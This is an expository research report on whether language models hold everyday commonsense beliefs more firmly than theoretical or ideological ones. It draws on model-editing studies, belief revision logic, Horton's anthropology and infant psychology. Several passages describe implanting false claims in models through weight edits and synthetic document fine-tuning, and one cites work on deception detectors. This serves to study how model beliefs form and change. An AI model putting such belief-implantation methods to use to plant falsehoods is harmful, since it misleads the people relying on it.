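# Are everyday commonsense beliefs in language models harder to change than theoretical ones?

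## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to continue any passage it is given. It can continue a question with an answer, so people use it as a source of facts, explanations and opinions, and researchers often speak of what it believes. Researchers have developed several ways to change those beliefs to correct errors, keep a model up to date or find out how it stores what it learns.

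Suppose an engineer wants a model to accept one of three claims: that a cup released in mid-air stays where it is, that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, or that rent control works. The claim about the cup contradicts an everyday belief, meaning a belief about ordinary objects, living things or people that nearly everyone holds without being taught. The claim about gravity contradicts a theoretical belief, meaning a belief about hidden entities, laws or systems that people acquire through teaching or testimony. Students learn from a teacher or a book, for example, that gravity weakens with the square of distance. The claim about rent control is an ideological belief, meaning a political or moral position that mixes factual claims (about rents and construction, say) with value judgments.

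Everyday beliefs seem to vary much less among humans than theoretical ones. The anthropologist Robin Horton used "primary theory" for an everyday picture of the world that he thought all cultures share, and "secondary theory" for their very different accounts of hidden things. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke trace part of this shared picture to core knowledge, a small set of early-developing systems for representing objects, agents, number and space.

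The strata hypothesis extends this division to language models. Under this hypothesis, everyday beliefs form a distinct layer in a model and are harder to change than its theoretical and ideological beliefs, even when the model starts out equally confident of both. One could test this by choosing an everyday statement and a theoretical one to which a model gives the same probability, then applying the same intervention to each at the same strength. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still affirm the everyday statement after it has abandoned the theoretical one. There should also be a clear gap between how much the two classes resist change, since heavy overlap would show only a tendency, not a distinct layer. Everyday beliefs should also be harder to change whether someone edits the model's parameters, trains it on new documents or argues with it.

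### How a model gets its answers and how people change them

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights in many small steps, each of which raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. They then train the model further to act as a helpful assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human ratings of the model's replies.

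Pretraining does not label sentences as common sense or physics. A child watches things fall for years before hearing of Newton, but a model trained only on text encounters falling cups and the law of gravitation in the same form, and the same rule adjusts the same weights for both. Such a model has no physical experience, so if its everyday beliefs are still harder to change, the cause must be in the text, the structure of the network or the later training.

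The prior probability of a statement is the probability a model gives it before anyone tries to change its answer. For a short factual completion, researchers can read it directly from the output. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts almost all its probability on "Paris" and very little on "Tokyo". A common measure of how unexpected a word is, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains, is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability. A certain word has a surprisal of zero. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, apply the same measure to the answer that an editor wants to install. For a subject *s*, a relation *r* and a new answer *o\**, they compute

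−log P(*o\** | *s*, *r*)

before the edit. With natural logarithms, a new answer that starts at a probability of one in ten scores about 2.3, and one that starts at one in a million scores about 13.8. Note that this is the probability of the new answer and not of the old one. A model could give the old answer 95% in two cases, with the remaining 5% sitting almost entirely on the desired replacement in one case and scattered over thousands of other words in the other. A fair comparison between everyday and theoretical beliefs would have to match both numbers.

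People change a model's answers in three main ways. Weight editing makes a small, targeted change to the model's weights to alter one fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) describes and criticises the usual procedure, in which the editor supplies a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and the new answer "London", and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model gives that answer. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller body of new text. One variety, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), uses many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. The third method leaves the weights unchanged and adds an instruction, a document, or a user's argument to the model's context, the text it is currently continuing.

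*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions, weight edits and SDF on the same set of false claims, including the inverse-cube law, and found that SDF often implanted a claim deeply where the other two did not. Methods of changing beliefs have no common unit of strength, though. Researchers measure editing in optimisation steps, fine-tuning in documents and persuasion in turns of conversation, so "equally hard to change" has a clear meaning only when comparing beliefs changed by the same method.

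### What it means to say that a model believes something

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026) based a test on this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probability estimates, decisions and bets. They then fitted a single hidden number per case to represent the model's degree of belief, and used answers to one kind of question to predict answers to another.

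The predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what strong models do with uncertain yes-or-no questions. It doesn't show how firmly those models hold settled beliefs, because Smolin and Wilder chose uncertain cases and did not try to change anything the models already took for granted.

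Hase and colleagues raise the prior question of what sort of thing would hold a language model's beliefs. One view is that a model is an agent with a single set of beliefs that aims at truth. Another is that it is a simulator of agents, which learned from the writing of millions of people to produce what any of them might say, so that beliefs belong only to the character it is currently voicing. A third is that it is a database of what people have written, whose entries need not agree. Hase and colleagues do not choose between these views. RLHF rewards truthful and consistent answers, which makes a model more like an agent, but nobody knows how much more.

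The simulator view has since gained support. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, which published the work, is confident that the account captures an important part of how assistants behave but less confident that it is complete. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which approaches the same problem from philosophy, adds personas to the existing candidates for what owns a model's mental states. Those candidates include the model as a whole and the model as it takes part in one conversation.

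How one should interpret an experiment on resistance depends on which picture of the model one accepts. Suppose a model says, after fine-tuning, that released cups hang in the air. If it is an agent, its belief has changed. If it is a simulator, it may have learned to write as a character in a world of floating cups, and a question in a different style could bring back the ordinary answer. If it is a database, an entry's resistance to change may reflect only how often, and in how many forms, it appeared in the training text. Layers could exist under all three pictures, but only in an agent would they resemble a person's refusal to doubt the obvious.

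Hase and colleagues add two difficulties that would remain even if models were agents. The first is that pretraining uses a fixed body of text and RLHF uses a fixed set of human judgments, so neither requires a model to learn how to revise a belief in light of new information. This gives little reason to expect that a few optimisation steps on one sentence will revise the model's beliefs rationally. The second is that a model can express confidence in two ways. It can assign 80% probability to the words "Cowboy Carter" as the name of Beyoncé's latest album, or it can assign near certainty to the words "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit may change one kind of confidence without changing the other, and an experimenter who measures only one may mistake a firm belief for a weak one.

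They also built an artificial setting in which the correct response to an edit was known exactly. They generated 204 million tokens of text about people and things from the Wikidata database, choosing how the facts depended on one another (for example, a degree from a school of architecture made a career as an architect more likely), and trained a model from scratch on this text. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability the model should assign to someone's occupation after an edit to that person's education. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. A successful edit can therefore change one answer without changing the beliefs that should change with it.

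In this report, a model believes a statement to the degree that it endorses the statement, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it across differently worded questions. This definition is enough for comparing kinds of belief. It draws on *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), which examines these three behaviours and leaves aside whether anything further lies behind them.

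### Entrenchment as an order of giving up

In logic, the theory of belief revision gives a precise account of what it means for one belief to be harder to give up than another. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision* (1992), distinguishes contraction, in which a person drops a sentence and adds nothing, from revision, in which a person accepts a new sentence and drops whatever conflicts with it. Editing a model's weights is an attempt at revision, because it installs a conflicting answer. In either case, logic shows that the person must give up some belief but does not determine which one.

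Take three sentences that someone believes:

1. Cups fall when nothing holds them up.
2. Nothing is holding up this cup.
3. This cup will fall.

The person lets go and the cup hangs in the air. Sentence 3 is false, and since sentences 1 and 2 together imply it, at least one of them must be false too. Most people would give up sentence 2 and look for a thread holding the cup up. But logic also allows them to keep sentence 2 and conclude that cups do not always fall.

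Gärdenfors and Makinson (1988), in *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment*, represented such preferences as an ordering. The notation *p* ≤ *q* means that *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*, and the ordering has to satisfy five conditions:

- Transitivity: if *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *r*, then *p* ≤ *r*.
- Dominance: if *p* logically implies *q*, then *p* ≤ *q*. Anyone who gives up *q* has to give up *p* as well, so it costs less to give up *p* alone.
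- Conjunctiveness: "*p* and *q*" is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts, because dropping either part is enough to get rid of the whole.
- Minimality: as long as the beliefs are consistent, the sentences at the very bottom are exactly those the person does not believe.
- Maximality: only logical truths sit at the very top.

In the example, the person who looks for a thread ranks sentences 2 and 3 together at the bottom and sentence 1 above them. Under a simple rule that Gärdenfors credits to Hans Rott, the person keeps only the sentences that rank strictly above the rejected one. If they reject sentence 3, they keep sentence 1 and give up sentence 2. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that every ordering that meets the five conditions yields a contraction procedure that satisfies the theory's standards of rationality, so the ordering determines how the person will revise. They also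 proved that every such procedure yields an ordering.

Entrenchment in this sense differs from probability. Gärdenfors introduces it for sentences that a person already accepts as fact. These all have maximal probability, but the person relies on some more than others for planning, inquiry and reasoning. The strata hypothesis depends on this distinction, because if entrenchment were the same as prior probability, everyday and theoretical beliefs matched for probability would be equally entrenched.

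The formal theory needs an entrenchment ordering but does not supply one. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that the theory offers limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. For a language model, the ordering has to come from experiments, which match the theory only loosely. The theory assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of every belief, which no model does. It also ranks beliefs by which one is given up when two cannot both be kept, whereas a typical editing experiment tries to overturn one statement at a time and records whether it succeeds.

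### Rival explanations of resistance

The simplest alternative to the strata hypothesis is that a belief's resistance to change depends on its prior probability. The belief that dropped cups fall may be hard to change because models assign it a very high probability, in which case an equally probable statement about electrons would be just as hard to change. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu provide some support for this view. In their tests, edits tended to be less effective when the new answer was less probable before the edit.

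This is not necessarily true, however. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, describes fine-tuning two small Llama models on false claims. The author estimated the models' confidence from their internal activity and found that related beliefs with probabilities near 0 or 1 shifted more than those near the middle. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a belief at 0.95 has far more room to fall than to rise. But unrelated control statements showed no such trend, so measurement noise alone does not explain it.

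Another explanation is centrality, the number of other beliefs that would have to change if this one were given up. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) compares a person's knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When experience contradicts expectation, people prefer to change as little as possible, so they revise beliefs near the edge, where a change has few consequences. Quine's example of a statement near the edge is that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Logic and the highly theoretical parts of physics lie further in. But Quine held that "no statement is immune to revision", and noted that some had proposed changing even the laws of logic to simplify quantum mechanics.

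Everyday beliefs, in the sense used here, are mostly general, unlike the belief about the houses on Elm Street. So a picture in which theory is protected and observation exposed does not necessarily reverse the strata hypothesis. A great many other beliefs depend on the beliefs that solid things persist when nobody looks at them and that people act on what they want, and Quine himself suspected that the belief in physical objects is as old as language. His deeper disagreement with any theory of layers is about whether beliefs differ in kind or only in degree. He called science a continuation of common sense and thought that, as posits for organising experience, physical objects and Homer's gods "differ only in degree and not in kind". On this view, we should expect resistance to change to vary gradually, with both everyday and theoretical beliefs spread across the range.

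A belief can be certain without being central. Sokol and colleagues point out that a person can be entirely sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain, even though little else depends on it compared with 2 + 2 = 4. They distinguish both properties from foundational status, which belongs to beliefs that help determine what counts as evidence. Central beliefs also make edits hard to evaluate. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that comes to believe the moon is made of cheese. It is unclear whether the model should then conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Nobody can list the right consequences of such a change, so researchers lack a standard for judging whether an edit to the most central beliefs has fully succeeded.

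Models may also have no stable order of resistance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as much more dependent on context than those of people or animals, partly because models so readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If so, a statement that resisted a weight edit might change immediately in conversation with a friendly user, and a ranking from one experiment would be a poor guide to the ranking in the next. In principle, this is the easiest rival explanation to test, by ranking the same statements by resistance under two different methods and checking whether the rankings agree. Separating the strata hypothesis from prior probability and centrality is harder, because the everyday and theoretical statements have to match on both.

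### Four contrasts that are easy to confuse

The beliefs about the cup, the law of gravity and rent control differ in several ways at once. If two turns of argument changed a model's view on rent control but argument never changed its belief about the cup, the reason might be that the cup is an everyday matter, that the model was more confident about it, or that it involves no value judgment. Each pair below differs mainly in one way.

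| Contrast | One statement | The other | What both share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday or theoretical | A cup falls when nothing holds it up | Gravity weakens with the square of distance | General, factual, almost certain |
| Probable or improbable | A cup falls when nothing holds it up | A cup breaks when it falls onto carpet | General, factual, everyday |
| Factual or evaluative | Rent control reduces new building | Cities ought to limit rents | General, disputed, about one policy |
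| General or specific | Planets follow elliptical orbits | Mars follows an elliptical orbit | Factual, theoretical, almost certain |

Factual and evaluative judgments are hard to tell apart mainly in ideological beliefs. A model might stop affirming that rent control works because it now expects landlords to build less, or because it now gives less weight to the security of current tenants. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which of these changed.

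Generality is the contrast most likely to mislead in experiments on single facts. The location of the Space Needle is neither an everyday belief nor a theoretical one, but a particular fact that people learn by testimony. Getting a model to place the tower in London is therefore little evidence of whether it would give up Newton's law or the belief that dropped cups fall. The theory of belief revision also contains two principles about generality that seem to conflict. By dominance, a law can never be more entrenched than an instance it implies, so "planets follow elliptical orbits" can at most tie with "Mars does", given that Mars is a planet. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes the basic idea behind entrenchment as that people should generally keep natural laws and give up single factual statements, because laws explain more. The two are compatible,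 since the facts that people give up to save a law are ones the law does not imply, such as that nothing is holding up this cup. But a study that compares everyday generalisations with isolated scientific facts, or scientific laws with isolated everyday facts, could find a difference in resistance that comes entirely from generality.

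## Evidence from anthropology: Robin Horton on everyday and theoretical thought

Anthropologists have long tried to explain why people who farm, fish and trade sensibly also blame illness on witches or angry ancestors. As Keita (2007) recounts in *Horton Revisited*, the French theorist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl thought such people reasoned in a "pre-logical" way. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who did fieldwork among the Azande of South Sudan, found that they handled practical matters by observation and common sense, and that their account of witchcraft was internally consistent.

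Horton, an Englishman who lived and worked in Nigeria for about four decades, thought that the part of African thought that puzzled Europeans had a close Western equivalent in science. In trying to explain what the two have in common, and what both add to everyday thinking, he came to distinguish primary from secondary theory.

### How theory takes over from common sense

*African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (Horton, 1967) bases its argument on a limit of everyday causal thinking. Common sense links an event to a visible cause nearby and shortly before it. For example, a pot broke because a goat knocked it over. This works well, but many events have causes that are distant, long past or of a quite different kind. To find those causes, people suppose that a few kinds of hidden things operate "'behind' or 'within' the world of common-sense observations" (Horton, quoted by Keita),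 and use them to connect events that had seemed unrelated. Horton held that gods and ancestors serve this purpose in African religion, that atoms and forces serve it in physics, and that in both cases people want to explain, predict and control what happens.

One of Horton's examples is illness among the Kalabari of the Niger Delta, where he did much of his fieldwork. A sick person's family first tries herbs, and no one needs to mention a spirit. If the sickness persists, the relatives call a diviner, who traces it to an ancestor the patient angered by treating kinsmen badly. The diviner prescribes offerings to the ancestor and a reconciliation with the kin.

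The bad behaviour and the sickness are ordinary events that anyone in the village could observe. Common sense does not connect them, but the appeal to the ancestor does. Similarly, a chemist who explains why a sealed can bursts in a fire connects two visible events through fast-moving molecules that no one can see.

The obvious difference between ancestors and molecules is that ancestors are persons, which Horton treated as a difference of idiom. He suggested that people build theories by analogy with the part of their experience that seems most orderly, which is social life in a small, stable community and the behaviour of inanimate things in an industrial society. In the first part of the article he complained that anthropologists had missed the likeness, some because they knew little about their own culture's theoretical thinking and others because the unfamiliar idiom misled them.

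### Primary and secondary theory

The 1967 article relied on common sense without setting out in detail what it contains. Horton filled this gap in *Tradition and Modernity Revisited*, an essay he wrote for Hollis and Lukes's collection *Rationality and Relativism* (1982) and reprinted in a book of his own in 1993. By then he regarded everyday thinking as a theory too, since even a remark about a broken pot assumes that there are solid things which last and act on one another. He therefore called it primary theory. As he described it, primary theory has five parts:

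- Objects: the world consists mainly of solid, lasting things of middling size, from about a hundred times smaller than a human being to a hundred times larger.
- Causes: things change one another by pushing and pulling, which requires closeness in space and time.
- Space: things are to the left or right of one another, above or below, in front or behind, inside or outside, touching or apart.
- Time: events come before, after or at the same time as one another.
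- People: human beings differ from other objects, and each person distinguishes self from others.

Horton thought that this picture hardly varies between communities, though some elaborate parts of it more than others. Their secondary theories, however, differ in kind. Some communities believe in a hidden world of ancestors and water spirits, and others in one of electrons and fields.

Horton explained the uniformity partly by biology and partly by practical needs. All humans have the same kind of hands and eyes, and for most of history all communities have lived by making and using tools together. Someone who shapes a spear or helps to carry a log has to keep track of solid objects, anticipate what a push will do, and tell a partner where and when to act. Primary theory suits these tasks, and Horton suspected that the tasks had also shaped the human nervous system during evolution, so that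 children are born ready to learn the theory. Secondary theories do not have to pass the same test in every community. A hunter has to be right about where a spear will land in order to eat, but may not have to be right about the ancestors.

These five parts form a framework with few particular claims. It includes the belief that solid things last, but not the belief that an unsupported cup falls, which even fits the push-and-pull idea rather badly because nothing visibly pushes the cup. Many of the everyday beliefs one might test in a language model therefore lie outside the core that Horton described. His argument covers them only to the extent that everyone learns the same things from having the same hands, tools and surroundings.

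### Other ways of drawing the line

The philosopher P. F. Strawson had proposed a similar core of concepts in *Individuals* (1959). He thought that some central concepts, including those of material bodies and persons, never change. His argument, which does not depend on evolution, is that speakers who want to discuss a particular thing must be able to pick it out for each other and recognise it again later. They can do this only by placing it in a single framework of places and times, which is made up of lasting bodies. If Strawson is right, anyone who talks about particular things needs these concepts, whatever kind of body they have and even if they have none. His argument is therefore easier than Horton's to extend to a language model, but it establishes less, because it concerns only which concepts a speaker must use, not how firmly the speaker holds any belief stated in them.

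Dan Sperber, an anthropologist who also contributed to the 1982 collection, later divided beliefs by how people come to hold them. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and spontaneous inference, and people hold them without thinking about why. People hold reflective beliefs because something backs them, such as the word of a teacher or priest, and can do so without fully understanding them, as most people who accept *E* = *mc*² do.

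Sperber's fieldwork in Ethiopia shows how intuitive and reflective beliefs can coexist. The Dorze told him that leopards are Christian animals that observe the fasts of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church, which forbids meat on Wednesdays and Fridays. They still guarded their livestock on those days, acting on an intuitive belief about leopards rather than the reflective one they stated. In Sperber's account, reflective beliefs range from loose opinions to firm creeds, so they are not necessarily weak.

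Horton grouped gods with particles, but the philosopher Robert McCauley argues in *The Cognitive Foundations of Religion and Science* (McCauley, 1999) that religion comes naturally to people and science does not. Science has arisen at most twice, in ancient Greece and in early modern Europe. It takes at least a decade of training, and even experienced researchers often reason badly about evidence. Religion dates from prehistory, occurs in every culture and can thrive without theologians. Scientists have also steadily reduced the range of events they attribute to somebody's decisions, whereas religious explanations still rely on agents, which people find easy to think about.

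McCauley (2023), in *Darwinian bases of religious meaning*, adds that people notice and remember ideas that break one or two intuitive expectations and keep the rest. Horton's angered ancestor fits this description because it has no visible body but takes offence and accepts amends. Anyone who knows how to deal with a living relative therefore knows roughly what to do. According to *Religion and Morality*, researchers in the wider programme claim that a limited set of untaught dispositions shapes the great variety of religious beliefs, not that belief in ancestors or creators is universal. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who studies how such dispositions constrain religious belief, regards them as one influence alongside economics, ecology and politics.

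If McCauley is right, beliefs about ghosts stay much closer to everyday expectations than beliefs about quarks do, though both concern hidden things. A study comparing everyday beliefs with theoretical ones might get a different result depending on whether its theoretical examples were ghosts or quarks. People also imagine ghosts as having most of the properties of living people. Someone who gave up the belief that people act on what they want would have to rethink their beliefs about ancestor spirits too, so everyday beliefs may be more central than the theories people build out of them.

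### Objections to Horton

One criticism of Horton is that he misunderstood the purpose of religion. Keita argues that traditional African religion, like many other religions, mainly seeks communion with ancestors and gods. On this view, if anything in African thought is continuous with science, it is practical and early scientific knowledge. Ogunnaike, in *African Philosophy*, likewise compares most African religious traditions to the schools of ancient Greece, which taught philosophy as a way of life. The philosopher Peter Winch had earlier suggested that Zande rites express an attitude to misfortune rather than a failed attempt to control it.

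Horton replied that such views reduce religion to "poetic jollification". His example of the illness is a better answer, because relatives who call a diviner after the herbs have failed plainly want the patient to recover. An offering can serve both purposes. The objection still weakens the contrast between the two levels, because if many statements about ancestors are not mainly meant to explain anything, their variety across cultures is poor evidence of how much explanatory theories vary.

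The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argued that Horton should have compared the traditional beliefs of an African village with Europe's own folk beliefs, such as those about ghosts, and not with the work of European scientists. Otherwise a difference between lay people and specialists will look like a difference between Africa and the West. Horton had partly anticipated this objection in 1967, when he observed that most Westerners accept scientific theories much as villagers accept the word of their elders. The objection also weakens Horton's contrast between Africa and the West more than it weakens his division between primary and secondary theory, which he found within every community. But an experiment on language models could repeat the mistake if it compared an everyday belief that all writers share with a theory that only specialists discuss, because the two would differ in how much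 text supports them as well as in kind.

It is also doubtful whether the two levels separate cleanly. *Alien Belief systems* quotes Evans-Pritchard as writing that "our body of scientific knowledge and logic are the sole arbiters" of which notions count as mystical, common-sense or scientific. If so, the observer draws the line, and a Zande might draw it elsewhere or not at all.

A dispute about Captain Cook tests this doubt. *Different cultures, different rationalities?* (Lukes, 2000) describes how Cook reached Hawaii in late 1778 during a festival for the god Lono, and how the Hawaiians took him through its rituals. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins concluded that they saw Cook as a form of Lono, and argued that culture shapes even what people perceive. Gananath Obeyesekere, also an anthropologist, replied that all humans share a practical rationality rooted in their biology. He thought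 people with ordinary discernment would be unlikely to mistake a foreigner who spoke no Hawaiian for one of their gods.

Lukes prefers Sahlins's way of interpreting the Hawaiians but finds no evidence in Sahlins's account that they failed to recognise objects and people, including Cook. Sahlins wrote that Cook was a manifestation of the god and "no less himself for it". Both sides can therefore accept that the Hawaiians saw a man, and they disagree about what else the Hawaiians took him to be. We would expect this if Horton's division is right. Yet Lukes also thinks that in societies like this one, what counted as common sense grew out of practical knowledge fused with ritual and other activities. People can share primary theory without treating it as a separate body of belief.

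Everyday ideas also enter science. *Agency, time, and causality* discusses the argument that many biological explanations covertly rely on an agent, because researchers write as if DNA, the brain or natural selection were one. Everyday thinking may vary more across societies about minds than about objects. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, which compares Fijians with North Americans, starts from the observation that these societies have different norms for how people should think about other people's minds. These norms do not refute Horton's claim that everyday thinking is uniform across societies, because a community can discourage talk about other people's thoughts while everyone in it still assumes that they exist. But they make the claim less secure for folk psychology than for objects.

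### Why little variation is not the same as resistance

Horton compared communities, whereas the strata hypothesis concerns how much a single model's beliefs resist change. Neither kind of fact implies the other. Languages vary greatly from place to place, but people can't be argued out of their native language. Conversely, Europeans once assumed that all swans were white, but gave up the belief when travellers reported black ones in Australia.

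Beliefs can also become similar across cultures even if no one holds them firmly. *Cognition Religious Ritual and Archaeology* explains Sperber's view that communication usually alters beliefs. If listeners in every culture remember a story in whatever form their minds find easiest, separate retellings will drift towards the same version, even though each listener readily changes the story.

Horton's 1967 article contains evidence that theoretical beliefs can be very hard to change. He argued that people in traditional communities knew of few alternatives to their theories and therefore held them absolutely. When a missionary told an Ijo man to throw away his old gods, the man asked whether the missionary's God really wanted people to climb a tall palm tree and let go. The man used the everyday certainty that people fall to convey how dangerous it would be to abandon a theoretical belief.

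Horton quotes a passage in which Evans-Pritchard gives a second reason for this firmness. Zande beliefs about witch-doctors, witchcraft and oracles form a web in which "every strand depends upon every other strand", so a Zande who gave up one would have to give up the rest. This interdependence makes each belief central, which protects the theory from change.

People can also protect a theory by giving up a less important belief. *When Rituals Fail* recounts a case from the Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor. A magician promises a son, and when a daughter is born, he blames a hostile rival for turning the boy into a girl. He keeps the general belief that magic works and gives up the assumption that nobody interfered, just as someone might look for a thread above a hanging cup.

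These cases show that a belief can vary across cultures and still be held firmly by the people who have it. They do not establish that people generally hold theories as firmly as common sense. Tylor and Evans-Pritchard reported failures that people explained away, but neither compared these with attempts to overturn an everyday belief. Horton also dropped his contrast between "closed" and "open" societies in 1982, when he accepted that traditional thinkers revised their theories more than he had allowed. To learn whether individuals hold everyday beliefs more firmly than theories, researchers have to study individuals, as psychologists do with infants and with adults who have learned science.

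A large language model is in almost the opposite position to Horton's traditional believer, because it has trained on accounts of Zande oracles, Newtonian physics and the critics of both. Horton thought that knowing the alternatives to a theory makes it seem less absolute, which would suggest that a model's beliefs about religion or politics are easier to change than its beliefs about falling cups. But hardly any text defends an inverse-cube law of gravity, so the same reasoning gives no reason to expect beliefs about physics to be easier to change than commonsense ones. It would predict that contested beliefs are easier to change than uncontested ones.

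Horton explains the uniformity of primary theory by the fact that people have hands, work together and get hungry, so his explanation does not apply to models trained only on text. Such models do learn from the writing of people with bodies, nearly all of whom take it for granted that solid things last and that pushes move them. *In What Senses Might Religion be Natural?* distinguishes two ways a belief could become universal. The human mind might incline towards it with very little prompting, or every culture might supply a great deal of prompting. The belief that others have minds could be universal for either reason. Text can give a model the prompting but not the human inclination.

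That kind of prompting is available for theories too. McCauley notes that after years of study, scientists come to find their own specialism natural, even though nobody is born with a feel for it. Similarly, if thousands of textbooks in a model's training data state the inverse-square law, the law could be as familiar to the model as a falling cup. Horton's evidence therefore gives some reason to expect models to assign everyday beliefs a high prior probability, but no reason to expect those beliefs to be harder to change than theoretical ones with the same prior probability.

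## Evidence from psychology: early knowledge and how it persists in adults

Some psychologists study what infants expect of objects and people before anyone has taught them anything. Others study whether everyday expectations survive years of science lessons. The second kind of study is more relevant to the strata hypothesis, because a lesson is a deliberate attempt to change what someone believes.

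### What infants expect of objects

In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that the human mind has four core systems, for objects, agents, number and space, and possibly a fifth for telling members of one's own group from outsiders. They argue against seeing the mind as either a single general learning device or a collection of hundreds of specialised ones. In her 2022 book *What Babies Know*, which she summarises in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), Spelke proposes six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

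Researchers have studied the object system most. Spelke and Kinzler describe it with three principles: objects move as connected wholes, they travel along unbroken paths, and they affect one another only by contact. Infants also expect objects not to hover in mid-air, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. The belief that an unsupported cup falls may therefore begin in infancy, even though it is outside the core that Horton described.

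Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants*, used a screen that was hinged to the floor like a drawbridge:

1. The infant watched the screen swing back and forth through a half-circle until the infant grew bored and looked away sooner.
2. An experimenter placed a box behind the screen, where the infant could see it while the screen lay flat.
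3. The screen rose and hid the box. In one version it stopped where it would have met the box. In the other it carried on through the full half-circle as if the box were gone, because the experimenters had secretly moved the box out of the way.
4. The experimenters compared how long infants looked at each version.

Infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box. They had already grown bored with this same movement, so its novelty can't explain the result. The experimenters concluded that the infants expected the hidden box to still exist and to block the screen.

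As *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains, longer looking shows only that an infant can tell two events apart. It does not show why one of them holds the infant's attention. Infants sometimes prefer familiar sights to new ones, and critics of the drawbridge experiment argued that infants looked longer at the full swing because it was familiar. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, concede that current tasks rarely let researchers distinguish surprise from interest, confusion or preference.

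Other experiments also support early object knowledge. Spelke describes one in which four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the infants were bored, the experimenters removed the block to reveal either one long rod or two short pieces separated by a gap. Infants who had seen the ends of the rod move together looked longer at the two pieces, so they had apparently assumed that the rod continued behind the block. Infants who had seen a stationary rod looked equally at both, which surprised the experimenters because adults see a single rod in either case. Newborn infants and newly hatched chicks show related abilities, which is hard to explain if everything about objects has to be learned from long experience.

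Some evidence also comes from outside industrial societies. The Pirahã of the Amazon, who reportedly have no number words beyond "two", can track only three or four moving objects at a time, the same limit that Spelke and Kinzler report for adults elsewhere. The Munduruku, also Amazonian, compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults. These tests measure what individuals can do, so they support Horton's claim of uniformity better than reports of what communities say they believe.

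But Spelke places core knowledge between perception and belief. It works automatically and unconsciously, like perception, but represents properties that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of something out of reach. An infant who stares at a screen has not affirmed any statement about boxes. At most, people build the everyday beliefs they can state on core knowledge, and a language model could repeat those statements without having anything like that foundation.

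### The dispute over early understanding of other minds

The evidence is weaker for folk psychology. In the standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble. Children usually begin to give the right answer, the basket, at about age four.

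In *Early False-Belief Understanding*, Scott and Baillargeon argue that children understand false beliefs long before they pass the standard test, which they fail for other reasons. They cite tasks that don't require the child to answer a question. Woo (2022) describes one in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*. Toddlers watched characters open boxes for someone who wanted a particular toy. If the characters had not seen the toy being moved, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be. The toddlers seemed to give that character credit for a good intention based on a false belief.

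Other results of this kind have been hard to replicate. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four tests that do not rely on the child's answers. They could not replicate earlier findings from the test of where children look in anticipation, or from the test based on interaction with an adult. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* reports two further failures in preregistered studies that used more realistic films.

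The largest test comes from ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers that repeats infant experiments across many laboratories. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) started with the difference between knowing and not knowing, which is simpler than false belief. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. Participants who track what the seeker knows should look ahead to the hiding place more when the seeker knows it.

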